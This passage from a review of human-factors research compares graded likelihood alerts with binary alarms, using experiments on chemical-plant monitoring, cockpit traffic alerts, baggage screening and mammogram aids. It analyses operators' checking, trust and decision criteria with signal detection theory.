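Clark, Ingebritsen and Bustamante (2010) found the same pattern in a follow-up. Graded alerts from an aid prone to false alarms gave the most accurate decisions and reduced the students' own bias towards false alarms. Clark and colleagues attribute the benefit to responses based on urgency, so the students may have taken the levels to show how urgent an alert was as well as how likely it was to be true. This makes the result harder to apply to alerts that grade likelihood alone.

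A low threshold also did well in the cockpit experiments of Wickens and Colcombe. Student pilots detected conflicts with a d′ of 1.89 when their aid produced about as many misses as false alarms. A second group, whose aid had a lower threshold and gave four false alarms for every miss, reached 3.38. The aids were almost equally sensitive, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain. Unlike in the Berlin task, pilots could see the other aircraft on a display, and about half of all passes were real conflicts. Because conflicts were so common, 70% of alerts were true even at the low threshold. This predictive value was about the same as that of the conservative alarm in Berlin, the other successful binary alarm.

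### More than four levels

*The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared three, four and five levels in a similar multi-task experiment with 48 participants. People made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, and the results for four and five did not differ significantly. Balaud and Manzey conclude that four is the best number.

The evidence for stopping at four is fairly weak. With 48 people spread over three groups, a small benefit from the fifth level could have gone unnoticed. The comparison also didn't include a binary alarm, so four levels' advantage over three has the same two explanations as before. Each added threshold makes it more likely that one falls near the point where operators should start acting, and people may have used that one and ignored the others.

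Older work had similar results. Zirk and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Shurtleff in which participants classified polygons as friend or foe using a binary alarm or a graded alert with four, six or eight levels. Four and eight levels both improved on the binary alarm, but the three graded versions did not differ from one another. Zirk and colleagues also point out that "four levels" can mean different things. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz made their fourth level by splitting the no-alert side in two, whereas the Berlin researchers split the middle alert. Each gives the operator different information, so a designer who copies only the number of levels may not get the same benefit.

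### Which option suits which task

A conservative binary alarm is the best choice when the alert is the only evidence, the operator has only one action to take, and the base rate and the consequences of errors are stable enough to set the threshold well. It requires very little of the operator, but the designer must decide in advance how to treat doubtful cases and accept that the alarm will miss some real targets.

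When one system monitors several conditions, a high threshold can also eliminate all alarms for some of them. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (2025) simulated alarms for nine symptoms that might worsen after a cancer treatment. When the alarm rate for each symptom was set at 10% of treatments, clinicians would have received at least one alarm before 36% of treatments. Applying a single risk threshold of 41% to every symptom reduced this to 10%. For most of the symptoms that still had alarms, the alarms were correct more often than before, but the system no longer gave any for nausea or anxiety. The earlier setting had detected about a third of the nausea cases. Separate thresholds, or a lower alert level for the rarer symptoms, would keep some of that information.

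A liberal binary alarm makes sense when a miss is so bad that the operator should act on every alarm, including the many false ones. Getting people to do so is difficult. A fixed rule, such as leaving the building whenever the fire alarm sounds, removes the decision that the Berlin students had to make. If operators can choose whether to respond and most alarms are false, the designer should expect them to ignore many alarms.

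The placement of thresholds in a three-level system deserves more attention than it received in the Berlin experiments, where the yellow alert was almost uninformative. Moving the upper threshold down to the boundary between amber and yellow would make red alerts correct 68% of the time and yellow alerts correct 18% of the time, and leave green unchanged. If people acted on every red and ignored nearly every yellow, they would make about 19 errors, as many as the four-level group in 2014, but only about seven would be misses instead of ten. This prediction depends on people following the less reliable red alert as faithfully as they followed the conservative alarm, which a designer could test cheaply.

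Four levels are most useful when the threshold for acting changes. Suppose that a plant normally treats a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, but as ten times as bad when a batch is going to a hospital. Operators should repair red and amber containers on ordinary days, and yellow ones too on hospital days. A binary alarm with a fixed threshold would be set wrongly for one kind of day, while the four-level system would need only a change of instruction. The two experiments did not test whether operators would follow that instruction reliably, because the students worked with the same penalties throughout.

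An extra level can also be justified if it leads to a different action. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) tested this idea for software that monitors business processes and raises an alarm when a case seems likely to end badly. Its simulations compared the best single alarm with a system of several alarms, each leading to its own intervention. Several alarms did better only under certain costs, mainly when the more expensive intervention did much less damage after a false alarm. A designer who wants a middle level should therefore be able to name the action it calls for and check that this action does little enough harm after a false alert to justify the level.

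## Using graded alerts alongside other work

In the Berlin experiments described so far, the light was the only evidence about a container. Many operators can also check the underlying data, but this takes time from other tasks, such as flying an aircraft. In theory, graded alerts save attention in this situation, because operators who act on strong alerts and check only the doubtful ones should have more time for other work.

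### What a check is worth

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often alerts at that level are true and on how much the interruption costs. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, sets out a rule for this choice. Suppose that a check always reveals the truth and costs c, measured in false alarms. As before, p is the share of cases at a level that have a target, and one miss is as bad as k false alarms. Acting without a check costs 1 − p on average, and ignoring the alert costs k × p. Checking is the best choice when it costs less than either:

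c < 1 − p and c < k × p

The smaller of the two right-hand values is therefore the most that a check is worth. For the three-level system in the chemical plant, with amber as the middle light, the values are:

| Light | Share faulty | Most a check is worth, k = 1 | Most a check is worth, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 88% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Amber | 29% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Green | 3% | 0.03 | 0.16 |
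| Liberal binary alarm | 43% | 0.43 | 0.57 |

If a check is as burdensome as 0.2 false alarms and k = 1, checking is worthwhile on amber but not on red, as the attention argument assumes. With the binary alarm, every alert is worth checking. The graded alert saves the operator 16 of 68 checks, which is equivalent to avoiding 3.2 false alarms, but acting on all 16 reds without checking leads to two unnecessary repairs. The net gain is therefore equivalent to avoiding only 1.2 false alarms per 100 containers. It would be larger if more of the alerts were red or if red were more reliable.

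When a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, checking a green light is slightly more useful than checking a red one, because a wrong green light leads to a miss, whereas a wrong red one wastes one repair.

### The first experiment

In a 1988 experiment, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers. The participants had to decide whether the numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. An aid used either a colour or a synthetic voice to indicate how likely a signal was.

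According to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded alert had no effect on tracking but improved decisions about the numbers when the tracking task was difficult, and only then. This fits the view of Sorkin and colleagues that graded alerts can help people divide their attention and need not add to their workload. Because tracking did not improve, the result does not support the stronger claim that graded alerts free enough time to improve the other task.

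The sample was also tiny. Later accounts put it at four people, or six in Schuler's account. The participants completed roughly 8,000 trials. That many trials make each person's results precise, but they don't show how much other people would differ.

### Acting on red and checking amber

Two of the Berlin researchers ran a more direct test in 2014. They divided 60 participants into four groups. Each group used either a binary alarm or a three-level alert, with or without a button for checking. The button opened a picture of the container's raw data, in which 15 green marks meant the container was sound and 16 meant it was faulty.

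A new container arrived every eight seconds. Participants also did the same subtraction task as in the other Berlin experiments, for the same points. Each aid gave 68 alerts in 100 trials. The graded aid split its alerts into 16 red and 52 amber, as in the three-level system above.

| Option to check | Alert | Acted on without a check | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Binary alarm | 70% | – |
| No | Red | 99% | – |
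| No | Amber | 31% | – |
| Yes | Binary alarm | 1% | 92% |
| Yes | Red | 63% | 37% |
| Yes | Amber | 1% | 92% |

Without the button for checking, participants made fewer errors with the graded alert, for the reasons given in the previous section. With the button, errors fell sharply in both groups and no longer differed between them. Participants with graded alerts completed more orders with or without the button.

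The attention argument predicts this pattern, although the reduction in checks was small. At these rates, a person would make about 63 checks in 100 trials with the binary alarm and about 54 with the graded alert. Participants checked nearly all the amber alerts, which outnumbered reds by more than three to one.

Two of the 16 red alerts were false, so a participant who acted on ten without checking would make about 1.3 unnecessary repairs and lose 2.5 points. Two extra orders, worth three points, would more than make up for this loss. In a workplace where an unnecessary action means shutting down a production line, the operator should check red alerts as well if there is time, because a few seconds of checking would matter little compared with a shutdown.

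The benefit of graded alerts for the other task is less certain than their benefit for decisions. In the later Berlin experiment with 44 students, which had no option to check, graded alerts did not improve ordering. The 2014 researchers concluded that the option to check reduced orders only in the binary group, but they found no significant interaction between the type of alert and the option to check, so the data do not establish that graded alerts prevent checking from reducing orders.

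Participants also rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100, before and after the scored trials. They trusted the graded alert more than the binary alarm, although both gave the same number of alerts. They trusted either aid more when they could check it. Among those who could check, trust in the binary alarm rose slightly over time while trust in the graded alert fell.

The researchers suggest that this fall came from which alerts people chose to check. Participants with graded alerts checked mostly ambers, so they kept seeing the aid's weakest alerts turn out to be false. If 15 of the 52 ambers were true, as in the three-level system above, about 35% of the alerts they checked would have been true, compared with 43% in the binary group. Another possibility is that trust matters less when a perfect check leaves little uncertainty. A later section covers whether trust drives behaviour.

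The check in this experiment was quick and always correct. In a 2008 experiment by Ernesto Bustamante, participants could look at gauge readings that still left at least a 12% chance of error. The readings helped people with a binary alarm but not those with a graded one. A graded alert already gives the operator some of the information an imperfect check would provide, so the check adds less.

### Workload in simulated flight

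Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, studied how people decide whether to check an alarm. Thirty students kept a drifting circle on target and managed fuel levels on one screen. A second screen, 90 degrees to their right, gave alarms about two engines. To respond to an alarm, the students had to turn away from the first screen and call up the oil temperature and pressure. They then decided whether to correct a fault or cancel.

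Each student used a binary alarm and a graded alert, for 30 minutes each. Each system gave 100 alerts, 18 of them true. Every alert from the binary alarm was a yellow "WARNING". The graded system gave 84 yellow warnings, 4 of them true, and 16 red "DANGER" signals, 14 of them true. The experimenters told the students how often each kind of alert would be true.

| Students responded to | Binary alarm | Graded alert |
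|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 54% | 37% |
| True alerts | 56% | 80% |
| False alerts | 54% | 27% |

With the graded alert, students looked into about 14 of the 18 faults instead of 10, and about 22 false alerts instead of 44.

Students who looked into a true alert and corrected the fault gained three points in total. If the alert was false and they cancelled, they gained one point and lost one. Students lost three points for ignoring a true alert and gained one for ignoring a false one. If p is the proportion of alerts that were true, looking earned an average of 3p points and ignoring earned 1 − 4p, so looking was better when more than one alert in seven was true.

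The binary alarm, at 18%, was just above that point, so the best policy was to look into all 100 alarms. With the graded alert, the best policy was to look into the 16 reds and ignore the yellows. That would have found 14 faults, about as many as the students found, while looking into only two false alerts instead of 22. The students could have used the alert levels to save far more attention than they did.

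Workload was high in the first and last quarters of each session, when students had to steer manually and deal with failing fuel pumps. They responded to 40% of alerts in those periods and 51% in the quieter ones. The graded alert's advantage on true alerts was larger when workload was high, since knowing which alerts to choose helps most when people have time for only some of them. This larger advantage agrees with the result from 1988.

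Bustamante (2005), in *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, describes a very similar experiment, also with 30 students. Graded alerts raised the students' sensitivity and improved their performance on the monitoring task. With graded alerts, they also responded to more true alerts at both levels of workload. The designs are so alike that the two reports may not be independent evidence.

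Graded alerts help less when nearly all alerts are true. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, gave 40 students similar flight tasks and made engine faults either rare or common, so that either 10% or 90% of alarms were true. When faults were rare, graded alerts raised accuracy in choosing which alarms to look into from 0.51 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When faults were common, accuracy was 0.50 with or without grading, and the students looked into nearly every alarm, whatever its level.

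### A traffic alert that brought no benefit

The clearest evidence against the attention argument comes from Wickens and Colcombe. In each of their two experiments, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching for aircraft that would pass too close. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds on a traffic display in the corner of the screen. The aid gave two or three levels of alert, as a coloured border or a spoken warning.

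Three alert levels did not improve detection in either experiment, and they sometimes worsened performance. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with three levels than with two. Only the coloured alerts caused this increase. Pilots responded faster with three levels when tracking was easy but more slowly when it was hard. In the second experiment, three levels reduced detection accuracy when tracking was hard, and the coloured version slowed responses. Sorkin and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with graded alerts helping only under high workload.

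*Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) describes four experiments of this kind, some with a memory task instead of tracking. Three-level alerts did not offset the harm that extra false alarms did to performance on the other task.

The Berlin researchers reply that this aid was hardly a likelihood alarm at all, because its levels showed how far away the other aircraft would pass. That is a fair objection, but the levels also differed in likelihood:

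| Output | Share true in the first traffic experiment | In the second | In the Berlin plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 81% | 71% | 88% |
| Amber | 48% | 50% | 29% |
| No alert | 28% | 14% | 3% |

Here "true" means that there was a conflict or a fault, even when the aid gave no alert. The levels separated the cases much less sharply than in Berlin. A pilot who acted on every red would be wrong about a fifth to a quarter of the time, or slightly more in the second experiment, and one who took no alert to mean no conflict would miss many conflicts. Pilots therefore had reason to check the traffic display whatever the aid showed. That display was always visible on the same screen, so checking it was quick and the levels could save little time. This may explain the lack of benefit at least as well as the use of distance does, but it doesn't explain why three levels made some results worse. Telling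 amber from red while tracking may have taken some attention.

### How a check changes the cry-wolf effect

A graded alert is one remedy for alarms that people ignore. Another is to let people check a binary alarm, and Manzey and colleagues tested this in a series of four experiments with 256 participants. The first, described earlier, had no option to check. In the second, 80 participants could open an image that showed whether an alarm was true. This took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on orders. The third experiment made the check longer, and the fourth added another task. The main response to alarms changed as follows:

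| Alarms that were true | No check | Eight-second check | Same check, with a third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignored | Checked | Ignored |
| 30% | Mixed | Checked | Checked |
| 50% | Mixed | Checked | Checked |
| 70% | Acted on | Checked | Acted on |
| 90% | Acted on | Acted on | Acted on |

Letting people check alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. In the second experiment, nobody ignored 90% or more of the alarms, even when 90% were false. Oddly, people made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but to about 87% when 90% were true, because they acted on many of the more reliable alarms without checking.

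Manzey and colleagues call the habit of checking nearly every alarm, however unreliable, "over-checking". Judged by points, it seems to have been wasteful only when just 10% of alarms were correct. An operator who ignored every alarm would then be right 90% of the time. Checking raised this to 98%, or about three more correct decisions in 42 alarms. Each one turned a loss of two points into a gain of two, so the checks gained about 13 points. But participants in the three conditions with the least reliable alarms completed about 14 fewer orders on average than similar groups in the first experiment, which lost them 21 points. When 30% of alarms were correct, checking gave about 12 more correct decisions than ignoring them, worth 47 points, which easily outweighed the loss from fewer orders. These comparisons are rough because different people took part in the two experiments.

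People also treated the two kinds of error differently, although they lost the same number of points for each. When 90% of alarms were true, many participants accepted a 10% risk of an unnecessary repair and acted at once, but when 10% were true, almost nobody accepted the same risk of a miss by ignoring the alarm. They may have felt that a miss was worse in a chemical plant, or that an error from following an aid is easier to excuse than one from ignoring it.

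Making the check take about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task, in which participants replaced coolant in a set sequence, reduced it more and brought back the cry-wolf effect. When 10% of alarms were true, participants ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90%. The added workload also reduced checks when there was no alarm. In the second experiment, when the share of green lights that were correct fell from 98% to 93%, checks on green rose from zero to about 40%. With the third task, the same fall raised them to only about 9%.

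Schuler combined results from 22 publications on people who use an imperfect aid alongside another task. As alarms became more reliable, people more often acted on them directly and less often checked them first. The two responses were equally common when about 70% of alarms were true. This figure is approximate because only three of the publications measured checks on alarms, but it agrees with the Berlin results, where participants checked amber alerts, 29% of which were true, and mostly acted on red alerts, 88% of which were true.

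A check can also harm the other task so much that it is never worthwhile. In an experiment by Schuler, 125 students kept a moving target in place while an aid searched drone images for threats. They could see only one of the two displays at a time. They lost about four points on the tracking task with each check, and a correct decision about a threat earned at most five. By the rule above, with k = 1, a check is never worthwhile if it loses more than half as many points as a false alarm, and here it lost about 0.8 times as many.

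The students nevertheless checked 63% to 85% of alarms in the first quarter of the experiment, depending on how reliable their aid was, and 40% to 65% in the last quarter. They adapted in the right direction but slowly, even with feedback after every trial. Designers can't assume that operators will discover by themselves which alerts are worth checking.

### When to provide a check

A check is most useful when it is quick, clearly distinguishes true alerts from false ones, and leaves the operator enough time for other duties. When no such check is possible, Manzey and colleagues recommend firm rules for dangerous settings. Airline pilots, for example, must normally obey every collision-avoidance alert. Manzey and colleagues also suggest automating the response to alarms that are true more than half the time, because people would act on nearly all of them anyway. This makes sense only if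 an unnecessary action does little harm.

The middle level is the natural one to check. The operator should act on red immediately if red is reliable, a delay is dangerous and an unnecessary action would do little harm. If the action is expensive or hard to reverse, and there is time, the operator should check red cases too. Green cases usually need no check, but if misses would be very harmful, the operator should check some of them as well.

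The designer also needs to count the checks this would require. At eight seconds each, checking all 52 ambers in the Berlin plant would take about seven minutes of a 13-minute session. An operator with several other duties could not keep that up and would probably start ignoring ambers, as people did with the least reliable alarms when Manzey and colleagues added a third task. It would be better to raise the lower threshold or tell operators which checks they can drop at busy times.

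When targets are rare, even red alerts may need checking. At a base rate of 1%, operators with the four-level aid would find one fault for every seven reds they checked, but only one for every 43 ambers. At that rate, they should check a red alert before starting a repair. They should check an amber only when they have time to spare or when a miss would be serious enough to justify 43 checks.

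## Judging an image with a graded verdict from the system

Some operators, such as baggage screeners and radiologists, always have the image in front of them and do not have to open a separate check. They have to combine what they see in the X-ray or mammogram with the aid's verdict. Most experiments have found little or no benefit from giving that verdict in levels, although levels ought to be useful, because a screener can treat the same faint shape differently under "Danger" and under "Warning".

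### How a verdict should shift the criterion

Robinson and Sorkin proposed the standard account, the contingent criterion model, in 1985. As Bartlett and McCarley (2017) describe it in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, the aid first gives its verdict. The person then sets a response criterion to suit that verdict, a liberal one after "target" and a conservative one after "no target". They then look at the image and say yes if their own evidence exceeds the criterion, so they can still overrule the aid if their impression is strong enough.

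The hit rate of the two together is

team hit rate = H × h(yes) + (1 − H) × h(no)

Here H is the aid's hit rate, h(yes) is the person's hit rate after the aid signals "target", and h(no) is their hit rate after it signals "no target". Replacing the hit rates with false-alarm rates in the same formula gives the team's false-alarm rate. The team's d′ is calculated from its hit and false-alarm rates.

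The best criterion depends on the predictive value of the verdict. Let p be the probability of a target after a given verdict, and suppose that misses and false alarms are equally bad. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the position of the best criterion as

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′(person)

A graded alert has a different p at each level, so the person needs a separate criterion for each one. For a screener with a d′ of 2 who uses the baggage aid from the first section, which was right 80% of the time, the best criteria are −0.61 for "Danger", 0.13 for "Warning", 0.69 for "Possible safe" and 1.50 for "Safe". This screener should lean very slightly towards no after a "Warning", because only 7 of the 16 bags with that message hold a forbidden item. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, all four criteria should be lower.

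### What the two can achieve together

The aid in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments had a d′ of 3 and no leaning towards either answer, so it was right 93% of the time. Suppose that it helps a person with a d′ of 2, who is right 84% of the time alone, and that half of the images contain a target. The best criterion is then −1.32 after "target" and 1.32 after "no target". With these criteria, the person confirms 99% of the targets that the aid finds and recovers 37.5% of those it misses:

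team hit rate = 0.933 × 0.990 + 0.067 × 0.375 = 0.949

The false-alarm rate is 0.051, which gives a d′ of 3.27.

A binary verdict hides how strong the aid's evidence was. If the aid reported its evidence in full, and its errors were independent of the person's, the best possible result would be

d′(team) = √(d′(human)² + d′(aid)²) = √(2² + 3²) = 3.61

This pair cannot exceed 3.61, however many alert levels the aid uses. Two simpler strategies are useful for comparison. In the coin-flip strategy, the person settles every disagreement with the aid at random. In probability matching, the person sides with the aid in 93% of disagreements, because the aid is right 93% of the time.

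| Strategy | d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 2.00 | 84.1% |
| Coin flip | 2.42 | 88.7% |
| Probability matching | 2.90 | 92.7% |
| Aid alone | 3.00 | 93.3% |
| Best use of a binary verdict | 3.27 | 94.9% |
| Best use of the aid's full evidence | 3.61 | 96.4% |

Perfect use of the grades would therefore prevent one or two more errors per 100 images than perfect use of a binary verdict, but imperfect use can easily add more errors than that. A person who shifts their criterion only half as far as they should after each binary verdict reaches a d′ of 2.95, slightly less than the aid achieves alone.

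Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much a binary aid can add for many combinations of person and aid. A good approximation is

d′(team) = √(d′(human)² + d′(aid)² − 0.3 × d′(human) × d′(aid))

Combining a person's judgment with an aid's helps most when the two are equally good. If each has a d′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person has 1, together they can reach only 2.06. The person then adds almost nothing and can reduce accuracy by overruling the aid too often. A good observer can also lose accuracy by following a poor aid.

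In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants usually moved their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, which researchers call "sluggish beta". Some participants also kept responding to a warning light that was unrelated to the system's state.

### Three experiments with a 93% correct aid

Bartlett and McCarley asked students to sort images of a fictional mineral. Each image was a square of random blue and orange dots, 52% of them in one colour, and students had to say which colour was more common. Every student judged 100 images alone and 100 with an automated aid, which showed its verdict for a second before the image appeared. The students knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after each answer whether it was right.

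The first experiment used graded advice, such as "Orange 2.14", where a higher number meant that the aid was more likely to be right. The second used only the colour. The third repeated the first, but with five points for each correct answer and a loss of five for each error. Each experiment had 36 students in its analysis. Treating orange as the target gives these averages:

| Advice | Hit rate, alone | Hit rate, aided | False-alarm rate, alone | False-alarm rate, aided | Rise in d′ |
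|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | .82 | .90 | .14 | .10 | 0.48 |
| Binary | .83 | .89 | .13 | .08 | 0.55 |
| Graded, with points | .82 | .90 | .14 | .10 | 0.58 |

The aid helped in all three experiments, but the students would have done better by copying its verdicts. Copying would have given a hit rate of about .93 and a false-alarm rate of about .07.

The students lost accuracy by shifting their criteria too little after each verdict. Over the three experiments, the best criterion averaged −1.19 after an "orange" verdict and 1.19 after a "blue" one. The students' estimated criteria were −0.54 and 0.60, about half as far from neutral. Their d′ was 0.69 below what ideal use of a binary verdict would have given, and 1.00 below the ideal for an aid that reports its full evidence. More than two-thirds of this second shortfall was therefore unrelated to the grades.

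Graded and binary advice produced similar average gains, but the comparison between them is imprecise. The binary group in the second experiment gained 0.07 more than the graded group in the first, with a 95% interval from 0.27 in favour of graded advice to 0.41 in favour of binary advice. Ideal use of the grades could have added at most about 0.31, and the interval does not rule out a benefit nearly that large. The low scores of both graded groups are better evidence than this comparison that students made little use of the numbers.

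The numbers were also hard to interpret because the instructions did not explain how quickly the aid became more reliable as its rating rose. Given how Bartlett and McCarley built the aid, a rating of 0.2 meant a 65% chance of being right, 0.5 meant 82%, 1 meant 95% and 2 meant more than 99%. A student could have wrongly assumed that a rating of 2 was twice as trustworthy as a rating of 1.

Even so, a simple rule would have worked well. Bartlett and McCarley suggest following the aid when its rating is high and overruling it otherwise. Suppose a student with a d′ of 2 follows every rating above 0.5 and ignores the aid below that. About 14% of images fall below 0.5, and the aid is right on only 68% of them, compared with 84% for the student. With this rule, the student would judge 95.6% of all images correctly, more than even ideal use of a binary verdict would allow.

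Of the strategies that Bartlett and McCarley compared, probability matching came closest to the students' d′, so designers could use it to roughly forecast how well people will do with a new aid. But it describes the students' behaviour poorly, because it implies that they leaned towards the aid's verdicts far more strongly than they did.

Two other accounts fitted the answers about equally well. In one, students shifted their criterion too little. In the other, they sided with the aid on a random share of disagreements, which ranged from almost none to almost all depending on the student. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first account because it implies that people behaved consistently. In practice, people who shift their criterion overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, whereas people who defer at random also overrule it when they are unsure.

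*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested the two accounts with numerical readings that were either easy or hard to classify. The best-fitting account was a mixture in which people sometimes shifted their criterion and sometimes deferred to the aid.

### Experiments that favoured graded advice

*Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) compared five groups of 23 students. The students looked for an abnormal cell among five irregular shapes shown for two seconds. Half of the images contained an abnormal cell. One group had no aid, one had a binary aid and the other three had graded aids. All the aids had a d′ of 2.

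The graded aids had a neutral middle level, so they gave no verdict when their evidence was weak. Swanson varied how wide this middle level was. The last column below shows how accurate a student would have to be on the neutral images to match the binary aid's overall accuracy, assuming that they followed the aid whenever it gave a verdict:

| Aid | Images with a verdict | Verdicts that were right | Accuracy needed on neutral images |
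|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 100% | 84% | – |
| Graded, narrow middle | 82% | 90% | 59% |
| Graded, medium middle | 64% | 94% | 67% |
| Graded, wide middle | 47% | 96% | 73% |

Students with any kind of aid did better than those without one. The three graded groups together did slightly better than the binary group, but the difference was not statistically reliable (p = .15). The width of the middle level made no reliable difference either. Students tended to agree with correct verdicts from the graded aids more often than with those from the binary aid, but this difference was also not statistically reliable.

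This design tests a different kind of grading from the baggage aid, which added information by dividing a binary alarm into "Danger" and "Warning". Swanson's neutral message removed some information, because the graded aids gave no verdict on images where the binary aid still gave its best guess. This made the graded aids' remaining verdicts more reliable. The trade-off favours people who can judge the neutral images fairly well by themselves, but Swanson had too few of these images to analyse how well the students did on them.

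Swanson took the idea from a 2009 experiment by Jason McCarley that used a simulated baggage-screening task. Bartlett and McCarley list this experiment among those in which people performed better with graded advice. According to Swanson, McCarley's participants were more willing to use a graded aid than a binary one. Between equally sensitive graded aids, they were more willing to use the one that gave a verdict more often. A designer who adds a neutral level should therefore keep it narrow, although Swanson's results don't confirm that its width matters.

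Shurtleff's friend-or-foe experiments gave clearer support for grading, but only when the polygons were hard to classify. In that task, people whose aid had only two levels had lower sensitivity than those with finer scales, while in the easier task they did about as well. This makes sense, because people who can tell less from the image have more to gain from knowing how strong the aid's evidence is.

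Shurtleff's participants also had an advantage over Bartlett and McCarley's because their aid reported a probability, so they did not have to work out what a rating of 2.14 implied. But they still did not use this information fully. When the aid showed only about a 20% probability of a foe, they said "foe" too readily, as people would if they shifted their criterion too little.

### Colour-coded advice on X-ray images

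Zhou tested the four-level baggage aid at 70%, 80% and 90% reliability. The analysis included 18 students, six at each reliability level. Each student judged 100 bags with the binary alarm and 100 with the graded alert. They also used a third version, the automated decision, which hid every image that the aid classified as safe. Zhou left that version out of the comparison of d′ because it changed the screener's task.

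The effect of grading depended on how reliable the aid was (p = .007). With the binary alarm, the students' d′ rose from about 1.8 at 70% reliability to 2.4 at 80% and 2.8 at 90%. With the graded alert, their d′ was highest at 80% and fell to 1.87 at 90%. Students did significantly better with the binary alarm at 90% reliability (p = .003), but the two alerts did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%. The aid's own d′ was 2.56 at 90% reliability, so students with the graded alert would have done much better by copying it.

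Zhou suggests that the extra messages were of little use when the aid was nearly always right and that they caused confusion. The extra messages can hardly explain the whole drop, because at 90% reliability only 16 bags in 100 received one ("Warning" or "Possible safe"). A student who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" message and guessed at random on those 16 bags would have a d′ of about 2.4. The students' d′ fell to 1.87, so they must either have been wrong on the doubtful bags more often than chance or have also overruled many of the confident messages.

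With six people in a group, one or two unusual students could also have produced much of the drop. Each person saw only 30 forbidden items with each alarm, so one extra miss lowered their hit rate by more than three percentage points. Zhou recruited 21 students, but three are missing from the analysis. Zhou explains only one of these absences: the student was removed for being less accurate than the aid. Removing someone for that reason is awkward in a study of whether people do worse than their aid.

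Zhou recommends graded alerts for less reliable aids, but the scores do not establish this. At 70% reliability, average d′ was somewhat higher with the graded alert than with the binary alarm, but the difference was well within chance. It is also unclear whether an aid of this quality helps. Zhou did not measure how well the students screened bags alone but estimates their d′ at roughly 2. If that is right, students with the 70% reliable binary alarm did slightly worse than they would have without it.

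The students also rated their trust in each version on five scales, which covered perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. The preferred version changed with the aid's reliability:

| Reliability of the aid | Highest average trust |
|---|---|
| 70% | Graded alert, on perceived reliability, competence and faith |
| 80% | Binary alarm, on all five scales |
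| 90% | Automated decision, on all five scales |

Of these comparisons, only the one for perceived reliability at 90% was statistically significant. The interviews give some reasons for the pattern. Students with the 70% reliable aid expected errors, checked "Safe" images carefully and wanted more information even if it took longer. They thought it unacceptable for the aid to hide images, which was reasonable because it would have hidden 9 of every 30 forbidden items. Students with the 90% reliable aid were happy to let it clear bags for them.

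These answers support graded alerts as something that people want from a weak aid. They don't show that people detect more with them.

### Whether a hedged message costs hits

A middle level usually has cautious wording, such as "Warning" or "likely". Operators may take such a message less seriously and miss targets that a firmer one would have helped them find. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested how firm and hedged wording affect the search for cancer in mammograms.

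Their 152 participants had no medical training. Each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had inserted. When the aid flagged an image for cancer, a message next to it read "Cancer Present" for some groups and "Cancer Likely" for others. On the remaining images, half of the groups saw no message, and the other half saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

The aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. Only 18% of its cancer messages were correct, so even the word "likely" overstated the chance of cancer.

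Hedged wording made people depend less on the aid. Their criterion shifted less between flagged and unflagged images when the message was "Cancer Likely" than when it was "Cancer Present", and the difference in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was also smaller. Because the aid was wrong so often, depending on it less could have been an improvement.

But hedging did not make people more accurate. The wording had no reliable overall effect on misses (p = .19) or false alarms (p = .69), and d′ was slightly lower with "likely" (p = .03). Of the four versions, the one that showed "Cancer Present" only on suspicious images led to the fewest misses. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that version in clinics.

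The evidence that hedged messages lead people to miss more cancers is suggestive at best. Much of it comes from the group that saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images. These participants missed more cancers when the aid correctly flagged them than when it showed no message, which Patterson and Kunar cannot explain. The other group with hedged messages did not show this pattern, so it may be due to chance.

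The experiment also did not test a graded alert. Each participant saw the same wording for strong and weak evidence, so "likely" carried no more information than "present". A graded alert would keep the firm wording for the strongest evidence and use the hedged wording for weaker evidence, so any loss of hits would occur mainly in the weaker cases. Replacing every firm message with a hedged one risks losing hits without telling the operator anything new.

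### Why levels add so little here

In the Berlin chemical plant, graded alerts reduced errors mainly because the liberal binary alarm had a badly placed threshold. Grading had less room to reduce errors in the image experiments. Swanson put the binary threshold midway between targets and non-targets, as did Bartlett and McCarley. That was the best place for it in their tasks, so people could do well by following the binary verdict. This explanation remains untested, because none of these experiments combined an image with a binary alarm as liberal as the one in Berlin. If it is correct, graded levels should help more at real checkpoints, where thresholds tend to be low.

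Researchers have much more thoroughly tested people's tendency to give good verdicts too little weight. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The weakest aid did not improve performance, but people used it almost as well as possible, since an aid close to chance deserves little weight. The two better aids improved performance, but by much less than they could have.

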